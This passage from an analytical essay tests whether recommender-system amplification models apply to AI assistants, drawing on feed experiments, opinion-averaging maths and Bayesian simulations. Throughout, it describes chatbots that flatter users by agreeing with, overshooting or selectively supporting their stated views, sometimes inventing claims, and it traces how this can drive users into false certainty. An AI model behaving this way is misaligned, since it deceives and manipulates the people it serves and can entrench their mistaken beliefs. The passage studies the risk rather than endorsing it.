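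The experiment also provides some evidence about liking, which the amplification models describe. When treated users saw a like-minded post, they were slightly more likely than control users to react to it, comment on it or share it. If exposure builds up liking, three months of reduced exposure should have made them less likely to do so. However, the like-minded posts that still reached treated users may have been unusually appealing.

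Political posts make up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees. At that rate, seeing 51 fewer like-minded posts a day would mean seeing only three or four fewer political ones.

### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube using real videos and recommendations from the site. They recruited 8,883 people across four studies. In the first three, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some participants always got two recommendations from each side, while the others got three that took the same side as the video they had just watched. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about the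 policy a week before the session and immediately after it.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Only the third study, on the minimum wage, found significant shifts. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. Both shifts are consistent with a filter bubble, but neither appeared in the second study, which covered the same issue with a different sample.

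In the fourth study, participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence about the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme, while others watched one that stayed at the same level. The escalation had no detectable effect on the views of liberals, conservatives or moderates. But moderates' views afterward differed somewhat depending on whether their sequence was liberal or conservative, so one-sided videos can move people without firm views in a single session.

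### Two experiments on X

Researchers have found that changing people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) can change their feelings. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ordered the feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers targeted posts with at least four. After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, they used a browser extension for a week to move these posts down in some users' feeds and add more of them to others'.

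Demoting hostile posts cut users' exposure to them by 91% and warmed feelings towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding hostile posts raised exposure by 23% and cooled feelings by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be very small. Short surveys within the feed showed effects in the same directions.

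Affective polarisation, or coldness towards the other party, is different from holding an extreme position on a policy. The experiment also varied how hostile the posts were, not how far they agreed with the user. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this second difference explains why such experiments have had mixed results, since changing the political leaning of what people see often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

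The experiment also found no feedback loop. The changes had no significant effect on how often users liked or reshared posts, and hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones. A recommender trained on those responses would have been unlikely to show more hostile posts to the users they had affected. Piccardi and colleagues suspect, however, that ranking by engagement already promotes hostile posts, because political posts attract more engagement than other posts.

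In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the feed as X had designed it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on shifted attitudes to policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined measure. Among people who had previously used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on these attitudes. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

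A feed that amplified everyone's existing views would have moved Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right. In this experiment, Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed, although the sample was too small for a reliable comparison. The algorithm had shown both groups more posts from activists on their own side and raised the conservative share of political posts for both. This looks more like persuasion by a slanted source than a loop that strengthens whatever view a person already holds.

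One part of the loop did appear when people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, so even a chronological feed then showed them more conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this helps explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. It is a weaker explanation for the result of Nyhan and colleagues, who demoted posts from like-minded accounts, including accounts people already followed.

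### Replies to the null results

Defenders of the amplification models can argue that the experiments were too short. A viewer might move by 0.01 on the YouTube study's scale in one session, too little for Liu and colleagues to detect reliably. Ten such sessions would add up to 0.1 if none of the effect faded, but if half the accumulated shift faded between sessions, the total would never exceed 0.02. The argument therefore depends on the effects lasting, and Nyhan and colleagues note that information's effects on opinions are often small and temporary. When Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of experiments in *PNAS*, many of the studies also found strong effects even though the median exposure was only 101 seconds. For an assistant that someone uses every day, the long-term effect similarly depends on how much of each conversation's effect lasts until the next.

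The participants' views may also have been settled already. Most adults have opinions about national politics, and years of using Facebook could have shaped them before the experiment began. Nyhan and colleagues found no larger effect among people who had joined more recently, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The settled-views explanation fits the 2021 Facebook model, in which drift fades as opinions become firmer, better than the 2019 theorem on strong degeneracy, in which drift does not fade. It is only partly relevant to assistants. Users probably have long-held opinions about gun control, but they may also ask about a business idea they had an hour ago, and none of these experiments tested views that new.

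Facebook is also only a small part of what most people read and hear, so even a large change to the feed may have little effect on the total. The same is true of an assistant when the subject is an election, which users also hear about from the news and colleagues. But a user may share a private suspicion about a friend only with the assistant, and then the user hears fewer other views to offset its agreement.

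Any experiment that randomises individuals may miss some effects. If an algorithm rewards outrage, creators may produce more of it, and both the treated and control groups will see the result, so comparing them would not reveal the change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design holds the supply of videos largely fixed. An assistant writes its replies on request, so no creators are involved who could adapt in this way. However, developers who train on users' preferences could make an assistant more agreeable to everyone at once, and comparing users of the same version would not reveal the effect.

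Another reply follows from the amplification models. In the two-video example, Joan's preference grew equally fast whichever side she watched. If people responded like that, an experiment comparing two feeds would find no difference, even while both groups became more extreme. Detecting the change would require a group that saw nothing on the subject. Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment of roughly this kind, in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. But deactivation removes friends, news, arguments and advertisements together, so the result doesn't show that personalisation was responsible. A study that compares only an agreeing assistant with a neutral one could also miss the change, because talking about a view at length might strengthen it in both groups.

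### How much support the models have

Recommendations do change what people watch and, on X, whom they follow, which supports that part of the loop in the models. The models also assume that showing people what they like makes their preferences more extreme, but this assumption has no comparable support. The experiments on X found changes in feelings and opinions, but hostile posts and a conservative slant explain those changes at least as well. Facebook's trial of demoting borderline videos did not test the assumption.

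The null results do not refute the models, because the lemmas of Kalimeris and colleagues allow growth too slow to notice in a lifetime. For the same reason, the models' consistency with these experiments is only weak evidence for them. The models give a reason to investigate whether agreement from an assistant strengthens beliefs, but the evidence from recommender platforms barely raises the probability that it does.

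## From serving liked items to agreeing with stated views

The recommender models might still fit an assistant better than they fit a feed, because an assistant responds to the opinion a person states rather than to what they watch. This depends on how closely the parts of the two systems correspond, and on several assumptions about how an agreeable reply would lead to an entrenched belief.

### The parts of the comparison

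| In a recommender | In an assistant |
|---|---|
| An item from the catalogue | A reply |
| A click or a finished video | Another message that continues the conversation |
| The list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes | The conversation so far, and any stored memory |
| Serving what the user will probably like | Agreeing with what the user has said |
| The change in liking after an item | The change in belief after a reply |

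A recommender has to infer what a person likes, and adjusts its numerical estimates a little after each response. An assistant usually keeps no such estimates. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that the language model receives the whole conversation again at every turn, along with any standing instructions from the developer and the user. Some systems add notes retrieved from an external memory. If Joan has written that she favours closing her high street to cars, that sentence is part of the text from which the model produces its next reply.

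Text describing a user can strongly affect a chatbot's replies. Bleick et al. (2024), in *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, found that descriptions of some German parties' supporters, such as those of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, swayed chatbots more than descriptions of other parties' supporters. An assistant may therefore shift its replies further towards some users' views than towards equally firm views held by others.

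The two kinds of record also differ in how quickly they change and how long they last. A recommender may need many clicks to register that Joan's tastes have shifted, but if she tells an assistant that she now wants the street closed all year, its next reply can reflect that. A recommender's profile of her normally survives when she closes the app, whereas an assistant starts with no record of her opinion if she opens a new chat with the memory switched off.

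The click is the loosest match in the table because a recommender treats it as a sign that the person liked the item, while a user who writes back to an assistant may be objecting. A closer counterpart is the thumbs-up that users can give to a reply, which may be used to train later models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* adds that later models may absorb, from newer data, the beliefs that earlier models reinforced in conversation.

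### Chat-chambers and single-person echo chambers

Several researchers have compared chatbots with filter bubbles and echo chambers. Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, argue that a chatbot can be both, because its software filters what users see and users converse with it. They asked 114 people in India and Ireland to identify openly LGBTQIA+ elected politicians, using either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google. On the first question in India, 3 of the 25 ChatGPT users and 24 of the 25 Google users got a correct answer. In later interviews, some participants said they believed false answers, and few had checked them.

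This is evidence of misplaced trust, but it provides little evidence about a feedback loop, because ChatGPT's mistakes did not depend on an opinion the user had stated. One participant called the supposed visibility of LGBTQIA+ people in Indian politics a "surprising revelation", so the answer is unlikely to have confirmed what that person already thought.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, come closer to testing a feedback loop. In their first experiment, 115 people researched a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, using either conventional web search or a conversational system. People asked the conversational systems more one-sided questions, even though every system drew on the same fairly balanced documents for each topic. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a conversational system that reinforced participants'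 views made their questions even more one-sided, so agreement narrowed what people asked for next.

Dohnány and colleagues give the fullest account of the loop, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. The steps are again affirmation and growing conviction, but they start from a fear instead of a hunch, and the researchers describe the result as a "single-person echo chamber". They are mainly concerned about people vulnerable to mental illness, though they expect subtler effects in the wider population. They acknowledge that much of the proposal is speculative.

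They also simulated 300 conversations between two copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini. One copy played the user, a worker who suspected colleagues of deliberately leaving them out of a lunch. The other played the chatbot, whose instructions ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in one side's message predicted more in the other side's next message, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

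A loop requires influence in both directions, but that influence alone does not show that the loop grows. Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.17, so an extra point of paranoia in the user would come back through the chatbot as about a sixth of a point. Whether the conversation escalates also depends on how much of each speaker's paranoia carries over from their own earlier messages. A more basic limit is that the simulated worker was a language model, so the simulation can show how GPT-4o-mini replies to paranoid messages but not how a person would react to those replies.

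The paper's title refers to a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that, in the classic account, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone close to them, whereas a chatbot is not ill. That is a fair criticism of the name, but it does not count against the loop, because a reply can strengthen a belief even if the software that produced it believes nothing. Dohnány and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming the software has beliefs.

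### The argument in four premises

Applied to users in general, the comparison with recommenders becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The assistant's replies lean towards the view the user has stated.
2. Being agreed with moves the user further in that direction.
3. The assistant then follows the user to the new position.
4. The steps do not die out, and other influences do not cancel them.

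The conclusion is that users' views become extreme and entrenched.

Researchers can test the software to check whether assistants lean towards users and follow them, but they need experiments on people to find out whether agreement changes anyone's views. The fourth premise is the hardest to check because it concerns everything else that happens to a person between conversations.

There is no loop without the third premise, that the assistant's position follows the user's. An assistant that always took the same side could still persuade the user, but its influence would end once the user reached its position. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) isolates this premise in a simulation. One simulated chatbot invents claims to support whatever the user currently thinks, while another invents claims at random.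 Both lead some users to become nearly certain of something false, but the first does so more often, however frequently the two invent claims.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only half of the conclusion. They describe how a person's position moves, but entrenchment is resistance to being moved. Suppose the shopkeeper's letter takes a position of −3 on Joan's scale from −5 to 5 and moves her a fifth of the way towards it. If she is at 2, the letter moves her by 1 point. If an assistant has already taken her to 3, the same letter moves her by 1.2 points, because she is further from the letter's position. She has become more extreme but no harder to persuade. To establish entrenchment, the argument needs another premise, for example that people give opposing arguments less weight after an assistant has agreed with them for a while.

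### Where the comparison breaks down

An assistant's user starts by writing something, whereas a recommender's user chooses from what the system offers. The user's wording can steer the assistant's reply even without sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* draws on research into web searches, in which people tend to type a phrase such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and do not notice that the wording skews their results. Joan also supplies many of the facts. If she writes that one selfish shopkeeper is holding up the closure, the assistant may have only her account to rely on, so even an impartial reply could support her.

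Writing the prompt also gives users more control. Joan can ask for the best case against the closure and get it within seconds. Dohnány and colleagues point out that users who dislike a chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start again. With a video service, Joan might have to find and watch enough opposing videos to shift its recommendations.

Another difference is that an assistant writes its reply to fit the user, while a recommender can only serve what somebody has already made. A recommender has no video about Joan's suspicion that her neighbour wrote the anonymous letter in the local paper, but an assistant can discuss that suspicion for as long as she likes. In the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, ordinary users avoided extreme videos because those videos appealed to few people. An assistant removes that protection because its reply only has to appeal to one person.

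A fitted reply could also push the user less than a recommendation does. If every available video about the closure is more strident than Joan, any recommendation on the subject would pull her towards a more extreme view, but an assistant can support a weekend closure without going further.

Like recommended videos, replies can also contain reasons, but videos address a general audience, while an assistant can answer the particular doubt that Joan mentioned two messages earlier. Giving reasons makes it difficult to avoid adding to what she supplied. A reply might state her position exactly as strongly as she did and still offer three arguments she had not thought of, which leaves her with more support than she started with. She can also check the reasons. If the assistant claims that shops in the next town took more money after a similar closure, she can look for the figures and may find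 that there are none.

Finally, people can read a reply as a judgement of their view, whereas Joan can infer from another queued video at most that the software predicts she will watch it. According to Dohnány and colleagues, chatbots sound fluent and confident whether or not they are right, and users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. A user who notices the sycophancy may discount the praise or even begin to doubt the view being praised.

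These differences make the first premise easier to satisfy for an assistant than for a recommender, which has to infer a user's views before it can favour them. They also make the second premise harder to carry over from the recommender models, because how much agreement shifts a user's views may depend on whether the user takes it as evidence or as flattery.

### Mirroring and overshoot

An assistant that agrees with everything might seem certain to make its users more extreme. A short calculation shows why agreement alone may not be enough. It is the present author's own illustration, and it uses a standard model of opinion averaging that Noah Friedkin, a sociologist, and Eugene Johnsen, a mathematician, developed to describe how people influence one another. Let *x*(*t*) be the user's position after *t* exchanges, and *r*(*t*) the position that the assistant's reply expresses. Then

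*x*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*(0) + *b* *x*(*t*) + *w* *r*(*t*), with *a* + *b* + *w* = 1.

Each new position is a weighted average of the user's original position, the user's current position and the position in the reply, with weights *a*, *b* and *w* respectively. The weight *a* represents the experiences and values behind the original opinion, which keep pulling the user back toward it.

In mirroring, the assistant repeats the user's position as strongly as the user stated it, so *r* = *x*. Joan starts at 2, the reply is also at 2, and the average of 2, 2 and 2 is 2. Her position stays at 2 however many such exchanges she has.

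In overshoot, the assistant gives the position back in a stronger form. Let *r* = (1 + *k*)*x*, so that a *k* of 0.2 means a reply 20% stronger than the user's own statement. The rule becomes

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*(0) + (1 − *a* + *wk*) *x*(*t*).

The overshoot adds *wk* to the push away from neutral, while the anchor holds the user back with strength *a*. If *wk* is less than *a*, the user settles at

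*x*(0) × *a* / (*a* − *wk*).

If *wk* is equal to *a* or greater, the user's position grows without limit. The threshold for *k* is therefore *a*/*w*.

In this example, *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.3. When *k* is 0.2, Joan moves from 2 to 2.12 after one exchange, 2.45 after five and 2.67 after ten, and ends near 2.86. The threshold for *k* is about 0.67. The table shows where she ends for different amounts of overshoot, first with no limit on how extreme replies can be, and then with replies capped at 5, the end of her scale.

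| Overshoot *k* | Joan's final position, replies unlimited | Joan's final position, replies stop at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mirroring) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 0.67 or more | No limit | 3.8 |

A little overshoot has a limited effect, but the effect increases steeply as *k* approaches the threshold. The last column shows that the runaway also requires replies that can always become more extreme. If the replies have a limit, Joan's anchor stops her at 3.8, however hard the assistant pushes. Real conversations may not have such a clear limit, because someone who already wants her street closed all year can then discuss closing the whole town centre.

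The anchor matters as much as the assistant does. Someone who thought of a business idea an hour ago has little experience to pull them back, unlike Joan, who may have used her high street for 30 years. If *a* is 0.05 and *w* is still 0.3, the threshold falls to a *k* of about 0.17. Starting from 2 with a *k* of 0.2, the user's view would grow without limit, or reach about 4.6 if replies stopped at 5. Greater trust in the assistant, which means a larger *w*, also lowers the threshold.

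The rule also shows that Joan's view moves much further when the assistant adjusts its replies to follow hers. Suppose every reply expresses a position of 3, whatever Joan says. She settles at 2.6. An assistant that always goes 50% beyond her current position gives the same first reply, a 3, but takes her to 3.8, even if its replies never go above 5. The two assistants would look identical in a test that examined only the first reply.

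Other people's influence can more than offset the overshoot. If Joan's neighbours, whose average position is neutral, have a weight of 0.1, taken from *b*, and *k* is 0.2, she settles at about 1.67, which is less extreme than where she began. Without the assistant, the neighbours would have brought her down to 1.33. Someone who looked only at a record of her opinions would see her becoming more moderate, and would have to compare her with someone who had not used the assistant to detect its influence.

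A mirroring assistant could affect Joan's view indirectly, by replacing her conversations with her neighbours. The assistant doesn't move her position itself, so if she talks to both, she still ends at 1.33. If she stops talking to her neighbours because the assistant is better company, she stays at 2. Her view is no more extreme than before, but talking to her neighbours would have softened it.

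The rule also makes it harder to choose a comparison group in experiments. An assistant that always expressed a neutral position would bring Joan down from 2 to 0.8, while a mirroring one would leave her at 2. An experimenter comparing the two would find a 1.2-point difference and might conclude that agreement makes people more extreme, even though the mirroring assistant had not moved her.

### Why a recommender overshoots so easily

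Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, apply almost the same averaging rule to a person who reads recommended news. Opinions range from −1 to 1, but every article takes a position of either −1 or 1. Readers are more likely to click on articles closer to their own opinion. A reader at 0.3 clicks on 65% of the articles at 1 and 35% of those at −1. The recommender usually serves the side with the higher click rate so far, and serves the other side with a small probability ε.

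If the recommender settles on the positive side, the reader's average opinion approaches

(*a* *x*(0) + *w*(1 − 2ε)) / (*a* + *w*).

In one example, *a* and *w* are both 0.15, ε is 0.05 and the reader's opinion starts at 0.3. It ends at about 0.6, twice as far from neutral. An even mixture of articles would have brought it down to 0.15.

The recommender in this model cannot mirror a reader's view. It has nothing at 0.3 to offer a reader at 0.3, so even its closest match is far more extreme than the reader. An assistant can write at any strength, so it can match a user's view or overshoot it. Rossi and colleagues' result therefore applies to assistants only to the extent that assistants overshoot in practice.

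Optimising for clicks also favours extreme readers, because the recommender's click rate rises as readers become more extreme. In the example, a reader who stayed at 0.3 would click on about 64% of the recommended articles, and one at 0.6 would click on 77%. It is less clear that the same applies to an assistant, because mirroring users' views might please a moderate as much as an extremist. In that case, optimising for approval would not favour extreme users.

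Because the recommender has to infer the reader's opinion from clicks, it can also get that opinion wrong. If the reader at 0.3 happens to click on an early negative article and ignore a positive one, the system may keep serving negative articles until the reader has changed sides, with an average opinion of about −0.3. An assistant is much less likely to make this mistake, because the user tells it which side they are on.

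Such shifts can be hard to see in surveys. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) analyses a closed loop between users and a recommender, and finds that the loop can greatly change individuals' opinions while the distribution of opinion across the population stays the same. If half of a town moved from 1 to −1 on an opinion scale and the other half moved from −1 to 1, the totals would not change. Researchers who want to test the four premises therefore need to follow the same people over time.

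Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that the reader in their model has no friends and that only recommendations influence the reader's opinion. The model therefore assumes much of the fourth premise. It also assumes that a recommended headline has its full effect on the reader's opinion whether or not the reader clicks on it.

### What each drift rule predicts

The averaging rule is one of several possible assumptions. The table shows the results of applying it and three other rules from the recommender literature to an assistant that mirrors the user's view, overshoots it or disagrees with it.

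| How the user changes | Assistant mirrors | Assistant overshoots | Assistant disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes feed on themselves (Kalimeris and colleagues) | More extreme | More extreme | More extreme |
| Moves part of the way towards each reply (the mere-exposure rule in Curmei and colleagues) | No change | More extreme for as long as replies overshoot | Moves towards the assistant's position |
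| The same, with an anchor at the starting position (the averaging rule) | No change | More extreme up to a limit, or without limit above the threshold | Moves part of the way towards the assistant's position and stops |
| Depends on the gap between reply and user (Sabin-Miller and Abrams) | No change | A small overshoot draws the user on, and a large one repels them | Mild disagreement draws the user closer, and strong disagreement repels them |

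Mirroring is enough to cause amplification only under the first rule, where a reply that exactly matches the user's view still pushes that view further. An experiment could test this by matching each reply to the strength of the participant's own statement and comparing the result with a group that did not discuss the subject. If the mirrored group became more extreme, that would be evidence against the averaging rules, provided the replies contained no new arguments that could have caused the change.

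The rules also differ in how a user responds to disagreement. Under the first rule, Joan holds her view more strongly when an assistant argues against her, just as she did after watching the opposing video. Under the averaging rules, she moves towards the assistant's position, and under the last rule, her reaction depends on how far that position is from her own. If people generally move towards an assistant that argues with them, the rule that makes amplification easiest does not describe their beliefs, though it may still describe their taste in videos.

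None of the four rules represents certainty separately from position. Someone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule would become more certain of a view if they treated the assistant's agreement as the independent opinion of a well-informed source. Mirroring could therefore make a person more certain even where it cannot make them more extreme.

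## Models of a rational user who talks to an agreeing chatbot

Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, can describe the changes in certainty that the averaging rules leave out. Two papers from February 2026 use it to work out how an agreeing chatbot would affect a user who reasons well and trusts the chatbot.

The rule is simplest when it uses odds. A 50% belief has odds of 1 to 1, and a 60% belief has odds of 1.5 to 1. Then

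odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose Joan thinks there is a 50% chance that closing her high street to cars would bring the shops more trade. She expects three in five shops in similar towns to have gained if closures help trade, and two in five if closures harm it. Reading about a shop that gained multiplies her odds by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, which takes her to 60%. Reading about a shop that lost trade divides her odds by 1.5. Only the difference between the number of gains and losses matters, so four more gains than losses take her to 84%, eight to 96%, and twelve to just over 99%, or odds of about 130 to 1.

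### One round of conversation

Chandra and colleagues built their model to explain documented cases in which people became convinced of outlandish beliefs while talking to chatbots. The user is unsure about a single yes-or-no question, and each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices a view, which the model samples from her belief. At 60%, Joan says that closures help trade in six rounds out of ten and that they harm it in the other four.
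2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts, such as the takings of two shops. It does not need to know the right answer.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply most raises the user's confidence in the view she has just voiced, and makes something up if it has to. Otherwise it is impartial, and truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. In the basic version she is naive, meaning that she takes every reply to be impartial.

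The likelihoods are the same 3/5 and 2/5, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. A sycophantic reply supports whatever view she states in that round, even if she stated the opposite in the previous one, so the chatbot isn't steering her toward any particular conclusion.

Suppose closures harm trade. In 40% of its reports, an impartial chatbot would describe a shop that gained, and Joan would gradually learn the truth. A chatbot with π at 1 reports a gain whenever she says that closures help. She then becomes more confident that they help, is more likely to say so again, and receives more support when she does.

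### How often the user ends up sure of a falsehood

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Users started with 50% confidence in the false answer, and the researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if that confidence reached 99% at any point.

Under the model's settings, users with an impartial chatbot became sure of the false answer less than 1% of the time, because they would rarely see twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones by chance. The rate was already significantly higher with π at 0.1, and rose to one half with π at 1. At that setting users get no information about the world from the chatbot, so they are as likely to become sure of the false answer as of the true one. Changing the user's starting belief or the confidence threshold altered the overall rates but not the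 pattern.

In the model, a chatbot that invents claims at random misleads fewer users than one that invents support for their views. A chatbot that always answered at random would lead about 23% of users to false certainty within 100 replies, compared with 50% for the sycophantic one. This is because random replies are as likely to weaken a user's false belief as to strengthen it, while the sycophantic chatbot's replies increasingly support the view she already leans toward.

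The count of users who ever reach 99% confidence in the false answer includes both lasting and passing delusions. Consider a user who is already convinced of the false answer and voices it every time. An impartial reply supports her 40% of the time and a sycophantic one always does, so more than half of the replies will tend to support her only if π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic, is above one sixth. Below that level, a longer conversation would tend to correct her, while above it the conversation sustains her belief without any further bad luck.

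### A chatbot that tells only the truth

Developers can try to stop chatbots from inventing claims, for example by making them look up and cite sources. Chandra and colleagues model the result as a factual sycophant, which reports only true facts but picks the one that best supports the user's stated view. Spirals were less common than with a chatbot that invents claims, but their rate still rose with π and was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1.

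The factual sycophant influences users by choosing which of two facts to report. If Joan says that closures help trade, it can name a shop that gained unless both shops lost, which happens 36% of the time. It supports her false view in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. Everything she hears is true, but she treats the selected shop as if the chatbot had picked it at random. With π at 1 and no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of users who start at 50% would become sure of the false answer. Once π passes about 0.42, replies to a user who is already convinced of the falsehood support it more often than not.

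These percentages depend on the simulation's settings, including the number of facts available. With ten shops to choose from, the chatbot could nearly always find one that gained. On subjects with a large and mixed literature, such as diet, banning the chatbot from inventing facts would therefore protect users less than it does in the simulation.

### A user who knows about sycophancy

The other remedy is to warn people about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues model this with an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates her estimate of π and her answer to the question together.

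Joan's advantage is easiest to see if she knows π. Suppose she knows that half of the replies are sycophantic and may be invented. When she says that closures help trade, the chatbot will agree 80% of the time if they do and 70% if they don't. Agreement now multiplies her odds by only 8/7, or about 1.14. Disagreement still divides them by 1.5, because only an impartial reply would contradict her. She would need 35 agreeing replies in a row to become more than 99% confident.

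In the simulations, informed users had far fewer spirals than naive ones. Their rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, but fell again once π reached about 0.6. An informed user can detect a chatbot that agrees nearly all the time, and she then stays close to her original 50%. When π was 0.8 or more, the chatbot that errs at random misled informed users more often than the sycophantic one did, because its errors do not depend on what the user says and are harder to detect.

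Combining both remedies kept the rate below that of naive users, but it again rose with π and was significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Informed users did worse with the factual sycophant than with one that makes up supporting evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts is harder to detect statistically than making things up.

Bayes' rule limits the informed user's remaining risk. If she starts at 50% and her model of the chatbot is correct, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. The naive user's risk reaches 50%. Both papers' alarming results therefore depend mainly on the user's false assumption about where the replies come from. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a small extra risk matters, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

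They also treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophant, but a worse reasoner can be harder to persuade. Someone who gives each reply half its proper weight needs 23 surplus replies rather than twelve to reach 99% confidence, and someone who ignores chatbots altogether is never deluded by one. People could be more vulnerable than the naive user because they enjoy praise, or less vulnerable because they are stubborn, and only experiments can show which.

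### Why the average belief need not move

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University, analyses a milder chatbot. Instead of looking for the most supportive reply, this one produces examples of the kind the user would expect to see if her stated hypothesis were true. The user again assumes that the examples come from the world. The proof that average belief stays put has four steps:

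1. The user's belief in each hypothesis *h* is *p*(*h*). She voices one of them, *h*\*, with probability *p*(*h*\*).
2. The chatbot replies with example *d* with probability *p*(*d*|*h*\*). Taking all the hypotheses she might have voiced together, the chance that she sees *d* is *m*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d*|*h*\*) *p*(*h*\*).
3. Bayes' rule changes her belief in *h* to *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / *m*(*d*). The denominator is the same sum, because *m*(*d*) is also how likely she thought *d* was.
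4. To average her new belief over all possible examples, multiply it by *m*(*d*) and add up the results. The two *m*(*d*) terms cancel, which leaves *p*(*h*) Σ *p*(*d*|*h*). The probabilities of all the examples under *h* add up to one, so the average is *p*(*h*), exactly where she began.

If 100 people, like Joan after one reply, are 60% sure that closures help trade, the chance that each person's next example supports this is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. On average, 52 of them rise to 69.2% and 48 fall to 50%, so the mean stays at 60%. It doesn't change because the examples match, on average, what the users already expected. People who are wrong learn from an impartial source because its examples surprise them.

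The average belief stays at 60%, but as the examples accumulate, nearly everyone's belief settles near 0% or 100%. Of the 100 people, about 60 end up almost certain that closures help trade and about 40 almost certain that they harm it, whatever the truth is, and none of them has learned anything about how closures affect shops. Along the way, a single example can make a person less sure, as it did for 48 of them in the first round.

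In this model, a group's members become more certain and their views move apart, but the group's average view stays the same. Preference amplification is different. Under the drift rule of Kalimeris and colleagues, a mild liking becomes stronger, and a group that leans one way leans further. A survey that reported only the average would therefore show no effect from the mechanism described here, and a rise in the average would not be evidence for it.

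The group's average stays constant only if the chatbot is no more one-sided than the user's hypothesis predicts. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot can be more one-sided than that. If it always gives the most supportive reply, about 74 of the 100 people who start at 60% eventually become certain that closures help trade, and 26 become certain of the opposite. Of 100 people who start at 69%, about 90 become certain of the view they leaned towards. The group's average then moves away from neutral, much as it does in the recommender models. Rational updating can therefore produce either pattern, depending on whether the assistant backs a view as strongly as the user's hypothesis predicts or more strongly. This is close to the difference between mirroring and overshoot.

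The Bayesian models also explain how agreement can lead to entrenchment, which the averaging rule could not. A single contrary fact can lower a person's confidence from 60% to 50%, but after twelve surplus supporting replies, the same fact lowers it only from 99.2% to 98.9%. Even if she isn't stubborn, doesn't dislike opposing arguments, and gives each contrary fact its full weight, she would need twelve such facts to return to even odds.

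### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it. Most people guess something too specific, such as numbers that go up by two, and then look for more examples that fit it. The rule in this version was that all three numbers had to be even.

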